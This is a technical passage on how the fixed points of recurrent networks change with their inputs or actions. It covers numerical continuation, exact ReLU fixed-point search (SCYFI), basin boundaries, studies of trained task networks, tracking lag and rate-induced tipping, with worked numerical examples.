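Numerical continuation takes one known fixed point and a path through action space, and returns the branch containing that fixed point. The simplest version changes the action slightly and uses the old fixed point as the first guess for the new one. This fails at a fold, because the branch has no nearby fixed point for actions just beyond the fold.

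Pseudo-arclength continuation avoids the problem by treating the action as another unknown and measuring progress along the branch. Let a be the position along the path. The fixed-point equation F(h, a) − h = 0 has one more unknown than it has equations, so its solutions normally form curves. The direction of the curve at a known point is a vector t = (t_h, t_a) of length 1 that satisfies

(J − I)t_h + (∂F/∂a)t_a = 0

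The predictor takes a step of length s in this direction to a guess (h_p, a_p). The corrector then uses Newton's method to solve

F(h, a) − h = 0

t_h · (h − h_p) + t_a(a − a_p) = 0

The second equation restricts the search to the plane that passes through the guess and is perpendicular to t. At a fold, J − I is singular, but the enlarged system is not if the fold meets the standard conditions and the step is short. The corrector therefore still works, and the procedure follows the branch around the fold onto its other arm.

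One step on the one-unit network shows this. At u = −0.35 the upper fixed point is at x = 0.727, and the tangent to the curve of fixed points, taken toward decreasing u, is (−0.938, −0.347) in (x, u). A step of length 0.1 gives the guess x = 0.633, u = −0.385. This value of u is past the fold, and the only fixed point there is near x = −0.97. The corrector adjusts both x and u, and it arrives at x = 0.624, u = −0.360. The slope of the map is 1.07 there and 0.83 at the start, so the step has gone around the fold from the stable arm to the unstable one.

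After each step, the analyst computes the eigenvalues of J. At a fold, a real eigenvalue passes through 1 and t_a changes sign as the branch turns back. A period doubling or a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation doesn't interrupt the branch, so the analyst can detect it only from the eigenvalues. The analyst then locates the critical action by repeatedly halving the last step. To follow a two-state cycle that starts at a period doubling, the analyst applies the same procedure to the map F(F(h, a), a).

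*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* states that continuation methods effectively work only in up to about five dimensions. This is an obstacle to computing surfaces whose dimension grows with the network, such as basin boundaries. But a branch of fixed points over one path of actions is a curve, however many hidden units there are. For 8,192 units, solving the corrector's linear system directly takes about 4 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per Newton step, which is feasible on current hardware. A single path cannot cover a two-dimensional set of actions, however, and the fixed points over such a set form surfaces.

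Continuation also can't find a branch that isn't connected to the one it follows. Suppose that the action weakens the one-unit network's recurrent weight, as it might through a reset gate:

x′ = tanh((1.75 − a²)x + 0.2)

At a = 0, the fixed points are 0.953, −0.277 and −0.865. The upper one lies on a branch that runs from a = −1 to a = 1 without a fold. The lower two exist only for a between about −0.51 and 0.51 and merge at both ends, forming a closed loop that can't be detected from the upper branch. A speed search at a = 0 could find the loop, so it makes sense to search at several actions first and then continue every fixed point found.

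Connected branches can also look disconnected when the action is limited. In the original one-unit network, the three arms don't meet if u is restricted to between −0.3 and 0.3. They join at the folds near u = ±0.362, so an analyst who continues the calculation past the limits can reach all three arms from any one of them.

*Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) uses a similar technique to look for different fixed points of one network. A directional fibre is a curve of states at which the step F(h, a) − h points along one chosen line. The curve passes through a fixed point wherever the step is zero, so following it can lead from one fixed point to another while the action stays the same. If the fibre has separate pieces, the calculation covers only the pieces it starts on.

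### Exact solutions for ReLU networks

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and this removes the need to search along the action. Consider the network

h′ = Ah + W max(0, h) + Ca + b

where A, W and C are weight matrices, b is a bias vector, and max acts on each entry separately. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every positive entry of h and a 0 for every other entry. As long as this pattern of signs holds, max(0, h) equals Dh and the network is linear:

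h′ = M_D h + Ca + b, with M_D = A + WD

Each of the 2ⁿ patterns for n units defines one linear region of the state space. Setting h′ = h gives

h*_D(a) = (I − M_D)⁻¹(Ca + b)

if the inverse exists. This is an affine function of the action, meaning a matrix times a plus a constant vector. It is a true fixed point only if its entries have the signs that D assumes, and each of these n conditions is a linear inequality in a. If the limits on the action are also linear, the actions for which the fixed point exists form a polytope, a region with flat faces. A grid is unnecessary here, because the inequalities give the exact range.

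Within a region, the Jacobian is M_D, which doesn't depend on the action, so a fixed point is stable for all actions inside its polytope or for none of them. Changes happen only at the polytope's faces, where some entry i of the fixed point reaches zero and the pattern changes from D to a neighbouring pattern D′.

Cramer's rule shows what happens to the fixed points at a face. It gives entry i of h*_D(a) as a fraction with denominator det(I − M_D). The numerator is the same for D and D′, because the two matrices differ only in column i, which Cramer's rule replaces with Ca + b. Entry i must be positive for one pattern and negative for the other. If the two determinants have the same sign, the fixed points therefore exist on opposite sides of the face, and one branch continues as the other, possibly with a different stability. If the determinants have opposite signs, both fixed points exist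 on the same side, merge at the face and vanish beyond it, which is the ReLU counterpart of a fold.

A network with one unit shows the second case:

x′ = 0.5x + max(0, x) + a

For positive x the slope is 1.5 and the fixed point is x = −2a, which is positive only if a is negative. For negative x the slope is 0.5 and the fixed point is x = 2a, which also requires a negative a. The network therefore has two fixed points for every negative action, a stable one at 2a and an unstable one at −2a. The determinants there are 0.5 and −0.5, respectively, which agrees with the rule. The two points meet at zero when a = 0. When a is positive, there are no fixed points and the state grows without limit from any start, which cannot happen in a tanh network.

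None of this applies directly to DreamerV3, whose GRU has smooth activation functions. Replacing them with ReLUs would not make the GRU piecewise linear, because its gates multiply functions of the state together.

### SCYFI

The remaining difficulty is the number of regions. With 20 ReLUs there are about a million patterns, and a computer can solve the linear equations for each, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰, too many to check. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (NeurIPS 2023) introduces SCYFI ("searcher for cycles and fixed points"), an algorithm that tries only some of the patterns.

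SCYFI takes in the network's weights and biases. It picks a pattern at random, solves for the fixed point and compares the signs of the solution with the pattern. If they match, the fixed point is real. If not, the algorithm uses the signs of the failed solution as its next pattern. After a set number of attempts, it restarts from a new random pattern. For a cycle of k states, it does the same with k patterns at once. It returns the eigenvalues and exact positions of the fixed points and cycles it finds.

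The one-unit ReLU network shows why restarts need a limit. At a = 0.2, the positive pattern gives the solution −0.4 and the negative pattern gives 0.4. Each solution has the wrong sign for its pattern, so the algorithm alternates between the two patterns. Because this network has only two regions, the alternation proves that no fixed point exists. In a large network, it would only mean that this start has failed.

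In the paper's tests, SCYFI needed far fewer attempts than an exhaustive search would. For networks with two units, the number of patterns it tried before finding the first cycle grew roughly linearly with the cycle's length. In larger networks built to have a known fixed point, with weights of realistic size, the number of attempts needed to find that point grew with about the square of the number of units. One trained model, of a neuron's voltage, had 20 ReLUs, about a million regions, and a stable cycle of 39 states.

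These results measure how soon SCYFI finds one object, not whether it finds them all. The paper proves that with enough random restarts the search will almost surely cover every region, but this takes on the order of 2ⁿ restarts. With 20 ReLUs, it takes about 4.8 million restarts to have a 99% chance of starting in any given region, which is more than the number of regions.

The proof of linear-time convergence has a similar limit. Its conditions imply that ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ < 1, so the network brings any two states closer together at every step. It therefore has exactly one fixed point for each constant action, and running the network is enough to find it. The proof doesn't cover the multistable networks for which a search is most useful.

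The paper's network has an input term, but the equations for the search leave it out. Replacing b with b + Ca restores it for a constant action. The paper varies weights rather than actions, and it locates bifurcations by running SCYFI on a fine grid and comparing neighbouring values, so it can also miss fixed points that exist only between grid values. The polytopes avoid this problem for actions, because once SCYFI has found a pattern at one action, the inequalities give every other action at which that fixed point exists. Crossing a face of the polytope leads to the neighbouring pattern, which amounts to continuation without numerical steps.

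### Basin boundaries in ReLU networks

A list of fixed points doesn't show which starting states lead to which attractor. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025, ICLR 2026) computes the basin boundaries of ReLU networks from the stable manifolds of their saddles. These manifolds are the surfaces of states that converge to the saddles.

The algorithm starts from a saddle found by SCYFI. Inside the saddle's region, the stable manifold is flat and contains the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have absolute values below one. The algorithm samples points on this flat piece, runs the network backwards until they enter neighbouring regions, fits a new flat or curved piece to them, and repeats. Running backwards requires every state to have a single predecessor. Training doesn't guarantee this, so the paper adds a penalty that favours it.

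The example networks have between 2 and 80 units, but the larger ones are almost linear. The 80-unit model, trained on a human electrocardiogram, has only four ReLUs and so at most 16 regions. A model of a cortical neuron has 25 units, six of them ReLUs, and can either fire repeatedly or rest. The closest point of the firing cycle is about 3.2 from the basin boundary, compared with 5.4 for the resting state, so it takes a smaller disturbance to stop the firing than to start it. In tests with two ReLUs, the running time hardly increased with the number of units. In models with 40 and 100 units, it hardly increased with the number of ReLUs either, as long as the algorithm visited only regions that the data reached. In the worst case, the running time doubles with each added ReLU.

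The equations in this paper have no input term. A constant action can again enter through the bias, but the resulting basin boundary applies only to that action. As long as the saddle stays in its region, its position is an affine function of the action and its eigenvectors don't change, so the flat piece of the boundary near it shifts without turning. Farther away, the boundary crosses other regions and can change shape, so the algorithm has to run again for each new action. If SCYFI misses a saddle, the algorithm also misses that saddle's part of the boundary.

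### What remains open when the action changes

As with the one-unit tanh network, a complete list of fixed points for every constant action doesn't determine how the one-unit ReLU network responds to changing actions. Suppose the state is −0.4, the stable fixed point for a = −0.2, when the action changes to 0.2. The next three states are 0, 0.2 and 0.5. If the action returns to −0.2 after two steps, the state goes back to −0.4, because 0.2 is below the basin boundary at 0.4. If the action returns after three steps, the state is 0.5, which is above the boundary, and it grows without limit.

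The list contains the boundary, but not how far the state moves before the action changes back, which depends on the order and timing of the actions. It also leaves out attractors that exist only while the action alternates.

Sussillo and Barak say their method could be extended to inputs that vary during the analysis. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* notes that a network with inputs can always be rewritten as a network without them. But the rewritten network must include a rule that generates the inputs, so analyzing it covers only the action sequences that this rule can produce.

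## Input-dependent fixed points measured in trained networks

Sussillo and Barak found a separate fixed point for each of 51 constant inputs to their sine-wave network. Later studies of trained networks connect input-dependent changes in fixed points to what the network does. None of the networks in these later studies is a world model, because their inputs are stimuli, task cues and symbols rather than an agent's actions. Some of them obey differential equations, dx/dt = R(x, u), for which a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of the linearised equation has a negative real part. In these networks, a fold occurs at an eigenvalue of 0, rather than 1 as in discrete-time networks.

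### A basin boundary that moves with the evidence

In 2013, Mante and colleagues trained monkeys to watch coloured moving dots and report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyse a 100-unit network trained on a version of this task:

τ dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu + noise

The input u has four entries. Two of them, s₁ and s₂, carry the evidence, and the other two indicate the context. The output should take the sign of s₁ in context 1 and the sign of s₂ in context 2. In training, the evidence took the values ±0.009, ±0.036 and ±0.15. A trial starts near x = 0 with only the context switched on, and the evidence follows.

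Marraffa and colleagues removed the noise, selected context 2, held s₁ at 0.036 and solved for the fixed points as s₂ rose from −0.15 to 0.15. Two stable fixed points, one for each choice, exist over the whole range and hardly move. At either end of the range, a single unstable fixed point separates them, but it is a different point at each end. One replaces the other through four folds, all between s₂ values of about −0.015 and 0.020. Two of the folds each create a stable and an unstable point, the first raising the number of fixed points from three to five, and the other two each remove such a pair. At s₂ = 0, a stable point near the origin attracts every trajectory that starts within 0.5 of the origin.

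A fixed-point search at only s₂ = −0.036 and s₂ = 0.036 would find two stable points and one unstable point at each value and miss all four folds. Of the six trained values, only ±0.009 lie in the interval where the folds occur.

The relevant fixed points lie on a curve. Nearby states approach it quickly and then move slowly along it, so one coordinate η can describe the rest of the trial. The curve is a spectral submanifold, the smoothest curve or surface that is tangent to chosen eigenvectors at a fixed point and that trajectories never leave. The software SSMLearn fits the curve and the motion along it to simulated trajectories. For s₁ = 0.036 and s₂ = 0.15, it replaces the 100 equations with one degree-five polynomial, which reproduces test trajectories with a normalised error of about 0.03.

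A simpler polynomial shows how the choice comes about:

dη/dt = (η + 1)(η − b)(1 − η)

The stable points at −1 and 1 represent the two choices, and the unstable point b is the boundary between their basins. A state that starts at 0 ends at 1 if b is negative and at −1 if b is positive, so the selected evidence can change the choice just by moving b across 0. In the trained network, the boundary is on the negative side of the starting state when s₂ is positive and on the positive side when s₂ is negative.

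The network can reach the correct choice even when the input pushes its state along the curve towards the wrong one. This happens at s₂ = 0.036 because the starting state lies in the correct basin.

Two further sweeps produced no folds. Changing s₁ from −0.036 to 0.036 in context 2 left the fixed points almost unchanged, as expected, because s₁ is irrelevant there. The other sweep moved the context gradually from 1 to 2 with s₁ = −0.15 and s₂ = 0.15. The number and stability of the fixed points stayed the same, but the unstable point moved, and trajectories starting near zero switched from one choice to the other when the two context inputs were equal. A change of context can therefore reverse the network's choice without a bifurcation.

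The curve persists through the folds. Marraffa and colleagues argue this from a theorem of Fenichel, which applies when states approach a curve faster than they converge along it. The eigenvalues at the fixed points meet this condition throughout the range of s₂. The theorem doesn't cover the critical value, so they add an argument for that case and work it out in detail for the first fold. One polynomial can't cover the full range of s₂, because the fixed point they attach the curve to disappears.

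Both choices remain stable for every s₂ in the range, so the network should also show hysteresis, meaning that once it has settled on a choice, a change in the sign of s₂ doesn't undo it.

### Line attractor or slow manifold

Mante and colleagues explained their network with a line attractor, a curve of slow points along which the state moves as evidence arrives and stays where it is when the evidence stops. Linearising the network at one of these points gives an eigenvalue close to zero along the line. The left eigenvector for this eigenvalue, l, is called the selection vector. A constant input b moves the state along the line at a rate proportional to l · b. When the context changes l, the same evidence can move the state in one context and have almost no effect in the other. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*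 calls this selection vector modulation and contrasts it with input modulation, in which the context changes the sensory input b before the network integrates it.

In the network that Marraffa and colleagues studied, the state moves along the line instead of resting at every point on it. With the evidence off, the line is the slow curve attached to the stable point near the origin, and the state drifts back to that point. With the evidence on, the state moves along the curve from an unstable point to one of the two choices.

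The line-attractor account explains how a network adds up brief, noisy pieces of evidence and why context determines which pieces count. The slow-manifold account explains where the state ends up under a constant input, even when the input initially pushes it the wrong way. During a long pause in the evidence, a true line attractor would hold the partial sum indefinitely, while the slow curve loses it at a rate set by the slowest eigenvalue λ₁ of the stable point. In pauses much shorter than 1/|λ₁|, the two would be hard to tell apart, so the line-attractor account can remain a good approximation within a trial.

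The folds could also explain slow decisions under weak evidence without requiring a line of fixed points. If the stable point near the origin still exists at s₂ = 0.009, a noise-free trial that starts in its basin never reaches a choice. Just past the fold where that point vanishes, a slow point remains, and the state spends a long time near it.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a network that solves a context-dependent integration task without the nearly neutral fixed points of the usual solution. The network has unstable fixed points with oscillating modes, but doesn't appear to use them directly to store the accumulated evidence.

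In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to activity recorded from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. A model in which context changes the recurrent dynamics performed as well as one in which context slightly changes the inputs, so the recordings don't show which mechanism the brain uses.

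### Inputs that select or sustain a rhythm

Marraffa and colleagues also examined a 100-unit network that outputs a sine wave at a frequency set by a single constant input. Its fixed point is unstable because one complex pair of eigenvalues has positive real parts. The state spirals away from the fixed point on a two-dimensional surface and settles into a stable cycle. For a target of 1.9 Hz, the cycle runs at 1.91 Hz in the full network and 1.92 Hz in a reduced two-equation model. A second model includes the input as a variable and predicts the frequencies to within about 0.1.

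Changing the input in this network deforms the surface and changes the speed of the cycle, but causes no bifurcation. A table listing only the number and stability of the fixed points would therefore have the same entry for every frequency. The imaginary part of the eigenvalues would give some indication of the cycle's speed, because it sets the speed of rotation close to the fixed point, but a large cycle can run at a different speed.

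In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) trained 32-unit tanh networks to learn a rhythm from sequences of two symbols, a and b. Each "day" has ten steps, five of daylight and five of night. The correct output for a is 1 in daylight and 2 at night, while the correct output for b is always 2. The network receives no clock signal, so it has to keep track of the time in its hidden state.

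The fixed point for each symbol was computed at every training step. At first, each symbol had one stable fixed point. Constant input drew the state towards it, and the state lost information about the time. The networks soon learned the correct response to b, but for at least half of training, on average, their accuracy on a rose only slowly from the 50% expected by chance. During this time, the approach to the fixed points became a decaying oscillation. A complex pair of eigenvalues then crossed the unit circle (a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation), and the state began to circle each fixed point indefinitely. The period of this rotation approached ten steps, or 36 degrees per step. Across 15 runs, accuracy on a passed 75% on average when the largest eigenvalue had an absolute value of about 1. Accuracy on a finally exceeded 99%.

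Changes in the weights cause this bifurcation, while the symbol is held constant. The fixed point for b usually lost stability slightly later than the one for a, so for a short part of training the same weights produced sustained oscillation under constant a and convergence to a fixed point under constant b. DelMastro and colleagues report similar learning results with GRUs and LSTMs.

Their other task requires the network to count the steps since the last a or b. At most steps, the input is a third, "null" symbol, which leaves the correct output unchanged. The trained networks have one stable fixed point each for a and b and two for the null symbol, one for each output. After an a or b, repeated null symbols bring the state back to one of the two null points, and its distance from that point indicates how much time has passed. The state takes about as many steps to arrive as the threshold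 the network must learn, which is 5 in the paper's text and 10 in its table of parameters. The second null point appeared after 89 training iterations on average, out of 452, just as accuracy on the time-dependent symbol began to improve.

The four stable points can't be all the fixed points. In a tanh network, the signs of det(I − J) at the fixed points under a given input must sum to 1. The two stable points under the null symbol contribute 2, so there must also be at least one unstable fixed point, which is a natural place to look for the boundary between the two stored outputs.

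### Following fixed points from one task to another

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, asked whether a network reuses the same fixed points for different tasks. Their networks have the update

h′ = 0.8h + 0.2σ(Wh + Vu + c)

where σ is a smooth version of the ReLU. This resembles a GRU with every update gate fixed at 0.8, and the fixed points are likewise independent of that value. In the 15-task networks, the input has 20 entries: one tells the network to wait or respond, four carry stimuli and 15 indicate the task.

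To move between two inputs u₁ and u₂, fixed points were computed at (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂, with α rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. In the first experiment, a 256-unit network had to remember a direction and later report it. During the memory period, the fixed points formed a ring, and the state's position on the ring stored the direction. As the input changed from "wait" to "respond", the ring remained at every step but rotated into a position where the output weights could read it.

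Another 256-unit network learned to report either the remembered direction or its opposite, depending on the task input. While the stimulus was on, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. All three persisted as the task input changed, and the unstable one moved smoothly, so the state went to a different stable point in each task. The mechanism is much like that of the decision network, where changing the context moves the basin boundary without a bifurcation.

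Driscoll and colleagues conclude that, in a 128-unit network trained on all 15 tasks, some pairs of tasks share dynamics and others don't. Two tasks that divide directions into the same two categories share an unstable fixed point, which moved smoothly and stayed unstable as the input changed from one task to the other. The dynamics weren't shared between a task that requires a delayed response in the opposite direction and one that requires an immediate response in the same direction. Between those two, the relevant fixed point jumped and its largest eigenvalue crossed 1.

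The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. In that comparison, the "relevant" fixed point for each value of α is the one closest to the state at the end of the stimulus period. A jump from one fixed point to another as α changes could mean that the first one vanished, or that a basin boundary moved past the trajectory while both still existed. Continuing the branch from the last value of α before the jump would distinguish these cases.

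Another limitation, which Driscoll and colleagues point out, is that a different path between the inputs might avoid the bifurcation. The one-unit network x′ = tanh(wx + u) is an example. If w stays at 1.75 while u falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the upper fixed point vanishes at u = −0.362. If an additional input first lowers w to 0.9 and returns it to 1.75 only after u has reached −0.5, the network has a single fixed point throughout, which moves smoothly from 0.976 to −0.976. Whether two fixed points belong to the same branch can therefore depend on which inputs can vary along the path.

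Marraffa and colleagues also found that the ring is not uniform. In a 256-unit multitask network during the memory period, it had only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. Two trajectories run from the unstable point to the stable one, one along each side, forming a closed loop. At the stable point, the faster of the two leading eigenvalues is about 101 times the slower one, so the state reaches the ring long before it settles at that point. A remembered direction therefore drifts slowly towards a single value.

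The two findings are compatible because Driscoll and colleagues accepted points with a speed function q of up to 10⁻³, which includes slow points. Almost any small change to the weights would also break up a continuous ring of true fixed points, while a loop with a few fixed points survives such changes.

Networks may differ in whether a ring persists between waiting and responding. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) uses numerical continuation to follow the fixed points of a 15-task network on the same memory task as the "wait" input changes from 0 to 1. Some branches of fixed points change stability. Trajectories converge to a single stable point when the input is 0, but keep the remembered direction on a ring-like set when it is near 1. Driscoll and colleagues' single-task network had a ring at both ends of the input range.

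*JEDI* (2026) tests whether such results can be obtained without the network's weights. Its method infers a network's dynamics from its activity, and it recovered much the same fixed-point structure for the four periods of the memory task. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes the 15 tasks as a test case for such methods.

Even correct fixed points and eigenvalues do not fully describe how a network responds to an input. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) compares two stable linear networks that have the same eigenvalues and produce the same trajectory from a chosen starting state, but a disturbance to unit y reaches unit x in only one of them. For example, one Jacobian could have rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0.8), and the other could have 0 in place of the 0.3. Both have eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.8. By the formula (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a,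 a constant push of 0.1 on y moves the resting value of x by 0.3 in the first network and not at all in the second.

### How many inputs the studies examined

| Study and network | Possible inputs | Constant inputs examined for fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Marraffa and colleagues, decision | four numbers | three one-dimensional sweeps, and zero evidence |
| Marraffa and colleagues, sine wave | one number | a range of values |
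| Marraffa and colleagues, memory | 20 numbers | one input |
| DelMastro and colleagues, time of day | two symbols | both |
| DelMastro and colleagues, counting | three symbols | all three |
| Driscoll and colleagues, 15 tasks | 20 numbers | straight lines between selected inputs |
| *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, memory | 20 numbers | one line, from "respond" to "wait" |

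The evidence and context values used to train the decision task can be combined in 72 ways, and the three sweeps pass through 11 of these combinations. All four folds come from a single sweep, with s₁ = 0.036 in context 2. Their positions could differ for other values of s₁, and varying the selected input in context 1 could produce a separate set of folds. In the 15-task network, the main analyses follow lines between the task inputs for three of the 105 possible pairs of tasks. Most points on those lines are mixtures of inputs that the network never receives in normal use, much as a world model with discrete actions would not normally receive a mixture of two actions.

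Inputs outside the tested set can produce new behaviour without any change to the recurrent weights. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that required responding in the direction of the stimulus. They then froze everything except the weights of one new task input and trained those on a task that required responding in the opposite direction. The networks learned the new task, but learning was slow and varied between networks. The dynamics changed qualitatively as the input was interpolated from an old task input to the new one, and the new task used a different fixed point while the stimulus was on. An analysis limited to the original inputs could miss this fixed point.

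Only DelMastro and colleagues cover every constant input that their networks can receive. But constant input is rare in the time-of-day task, where the input at each step is randomly a or b. Training sequences are 60 symbols long, so there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences, and only two of them are constant.

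## What replaces a fixed point when actions change over time

A fixed point is defined for one constant action. When the action changes at every step, each step applies a different map to the hidden state, which may never come near a fixed point of any of them. For example, the map x′ = 0.5x + a has a stable fixed point at 2a. If a alternates between 1 and −1, the fixed point alternates between 2 and −2, but the state settles into alternating between 2/3 and −2/3. The fixed points of the current action only show where the state would go if the action stopped changing.

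### The tracking lag

If the action changes slowly, the state follows the moving fixed point at a short distance. Let h_k be the state at step k, a_k the action that acts on it, and e_k = h_k − h*(a_k) the displacement of the state from the current fixed point. Suppose the action changes by the same small amount Δa at every step. One step of the map multiplies the displacement by roughly J, while the fixed point moves by (dh*/da) Δa. Hence

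e_{k+1} ≈ J e_k − (dh*/da) Δa

If the fixed point is stable and J changes little while e settles, the displacement approaches the value that this equation leaves unchanged:

e ≈ −(I − J)⁻¹ (dh*/da) Δa

The minus sign means that the state trails behind the fixed point. Since dh*/da equals (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a, the lag contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹ twice. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the two factors together multiply the one-step push from Δa by 1/(1 − λ)², which is 4 for λ = 0.5 and 10,000 for λ = 0.99. In a GRU whose units share one update-gate value g, the gate leaves dh*/da unchanged but multiplies the lag by 1/(1 − g).

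Near a fold, both factors grow. In the reduced equation y′ = y − m − cy², the stable fixed point for negative m is y = √(|m|/c), and the slope there is 1 − 2√(c|m|). If m rises by v per step, the predicted lag is v/(4c|m|), which grows without bound as m approaches zero. The real lag stays finite because the linear approximation fails once the lag is comparable to the distance between the two merging fixed points, which happens when |m| is of order v^(2/3).

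*Slow Passage through a Saddle-Node Bifurcation in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Chu, Lin and Tsai, 2023) proves these scalings for a discrete map whose parameter moves through a fold at a slow rate ε. The lag is of order ε divided by the distance to the fold until that distance is about ε^(2/3). From there until a similar distance beyond the fold, the state is of order ε^(1/3), and then it falls away. A sweep that is 1,000 times slower therefore tips 100 times closer to the fold. The proof requires a fine time step. With coarse steps, the slope at the fixed point is far below −1, so the state can overshoot the fixed point and tip before the fold.

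The one-unit network x′ = tanh(1.75x + u) shows both the lag and the delay. The values below are from a run that starts at the upper fixed point with u = 0 and lowers u by 0.01 per step.

| Action u | Fixed point | State | Lag | Lag by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.901 | 0.905 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| −0.2 | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| −0.3 | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| −0.35 | 0.727 | 0.777 | 0.050 | 0.155 |

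The upper fixed point vanishes at u = −0.362, but the state is still at 0.70 when u reaches −0.4 and doesn't cross zero until u is about −0.48. Solving the reduced equation with a steadily rising m gives a delay of about 2.7η^(2/3) for a change of η per step. For η = 0.01 the delay is 0.125, so the predicted drop is near u = −0.487.

An action can pass a fold and return without any lasting effect. If u stops falling at −0.4 and rises again by 0.01 per step, the network has no upper fixed point for seven steps. The state falls to 0.65 and then climbs back to the upper branch.

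### Rate-induced tipping

Conversely, the fixed point can exist and be stable throughout but move so fast that the state ends up in another basin. *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Kiers, 2019) defines this for maps whose parameter moves smoothly from one limiting value to another, with a rate r that sets only how fast it moves. The state starts at the stable fixed point in the distant past. If, for some r, it does not end at the final position of that fixed point, the system shows rate-induced tipping.

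One of Kiers's examples is

x′ = 2(x − a) / (1 + (x − a)²)² + a

where a is the action. Changing a only slides the whole picture along, so no bifurcation ever occurs. The stable fixed points are at a + 0.644 and a − 0.644, and the basin boundary between them is the unstable fixed point at a. Let the action at step n be tanh(rn), which rises from −1 to 1. With r = 0.2 the state follows the upper fixed point and always stays at least 0.41 above the boundary. With r = 0.5 it falls behind:

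| Step n | Basin boundary | Upper fixed point | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.762 | −0.118 | −0.256 |
| −1 | −0.462 | 0.181 | −0.120 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.644 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 1.106 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 1.405 | −0.034 |

The boundary moves past the state between steps 0 and 1, and the state goes to the lower fixed point, which ends at 0.356. Both runs cover the same range of actions in the same order.

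The distance z = x − a between state and boundary explains the difference. If a rises by d in one step, z becomes 2z/(1 + z²)² − d. For positive z, the first term exceeds z by at most 0.207, so a steady rise of more than 0.207 per step eventually moves the boundary past the state. If a never changes by more than 0.2 per step in either direction, z stays between 0.327 and 0.857 if it starts there. The state then remains in the upper basin for every action sequence within this limit, not just for the tanh schedule.

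Kiers proves that if the action changes slowly enough, the state can always follow a stable fixed point. But if the fixed point for one action lies in the basin of another attractor for a later action on the path, some way of timing the changes along that path causes tipping. In the example, this condition holds whenever the later action is more than 0.644 above the earlier one.

Passing this test does not make a map safe, even with one hidden unit, because a map can overshoot in a single step. Kiers shows this with

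x′ = 0.25((x − a)² − (x − a)) + a

The stable fixed point is at a, and its basin runs from a − 4 to a + 5. Suppose the state starts at 0 and the action is 0 except for one step at a = 3. The state 0 is in the basin for a = 3, and the fixed point for a = 3 is in the basin for a = 0. But that step takes the state to 6, past the basin's upper limit of 5 for a = 0, and the state then grows without bound. This cannot happen in a differential equation with one variable. Discretising a differential equation can also change the outcome, because the map holds the parameter constant during each step. In another of Kiers's examples, the continuous system tracks its fixed point while the corresponding map tips.

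Kiers rules out tipping by using sets of states instead of fixed points. Suppose each action on the path has a set of states that it maps into itself. If these sets never shrink along the path and the last one lies in the right basin, then no rate causes tipping. The one-unit tanh network meets this condition when u stays between −0.3 and 0.3. The upper fixed point for u = −0.3 is 0.801, and a higher state or action always gives a higher next state, so a state at or above 0.801 never falls below it.

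Without such a set, testing a few rates can mislead. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (Wang, Zheng and Altmann, 2026) constructs a piecewise-linear map whose state tracks the fixed point for all rates below 0.771 and tips for all rates above 1.073. Between these values the two outcomes alternate on a fractal set, and two rates near 0.962 that differ by only 10⁻⁹ have opposite outcomes. This happens because the state wanders chaotically among infinitely many unstable orbits on the basin boundary before it settles. The Hénon map, a standard two-variable example that was not designed to show this effect, behaves similarly for some parameter values.

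### Entire solutions

A changing action sequence rarely leaves any state fixed, but it does have trajectories that play a similar role. An entire solution for an action sequence is a sequence of states, one for every past and future step, that obeys

h_{k+1} = F(h_k, a_k) for every integer k

Under a constant action, a fixed point repeated forever is an entire solution. For x′ = 0.5x + a, the only bounded entire solution is

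x_k = a_{k−1} + 0.5a_{k−2} + 0.25a_{k−3} + …

so the state is a weighted sum of past actions, with older actions counting less. If the actions alternate between 1 and −1, the sum gives the values 2/3 and −2/3 from before.

Manjunath, Tiňo and Jaeger use a small example in *Theory of Input Driven Dynamical Systems* to show why an attractor must now depend on time. Their system acts on the interval from 0 to 1, applying 1 − x² at even steps and x² at odd steps. Starting from 0 at an even step, the state repeats the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0, and starting from 1 it repeats 1, 0, 0, 1. Both solutions attract nearby states, so calling the set {0, 1} the attractor would not show which of the two a trajectory follows. The fixed points of the individual maps don't identify the attractors either, because one step in four, x² acts on the state 1, which is an unstable fixed point of that map. A repelling entire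 solution lies between the two patterns and alternates between about 0.525 and 0.724.

When actions change over time, a solution can attract states in two senses. In pullback attraction, the network starts from all possible states at an earlier step, and the states it reaches at a fixed present step converge to the solution as the start moves further into the past. In forward attraction, the starting step is fixed and the states converge to the solution as the network runs into the future. Under a constant action, the two are equivalent because only the number of elapsed steps matters. Under a changing action, the past and the future can have different dynamics, so a solution can attract in one sense without attracting in the other.

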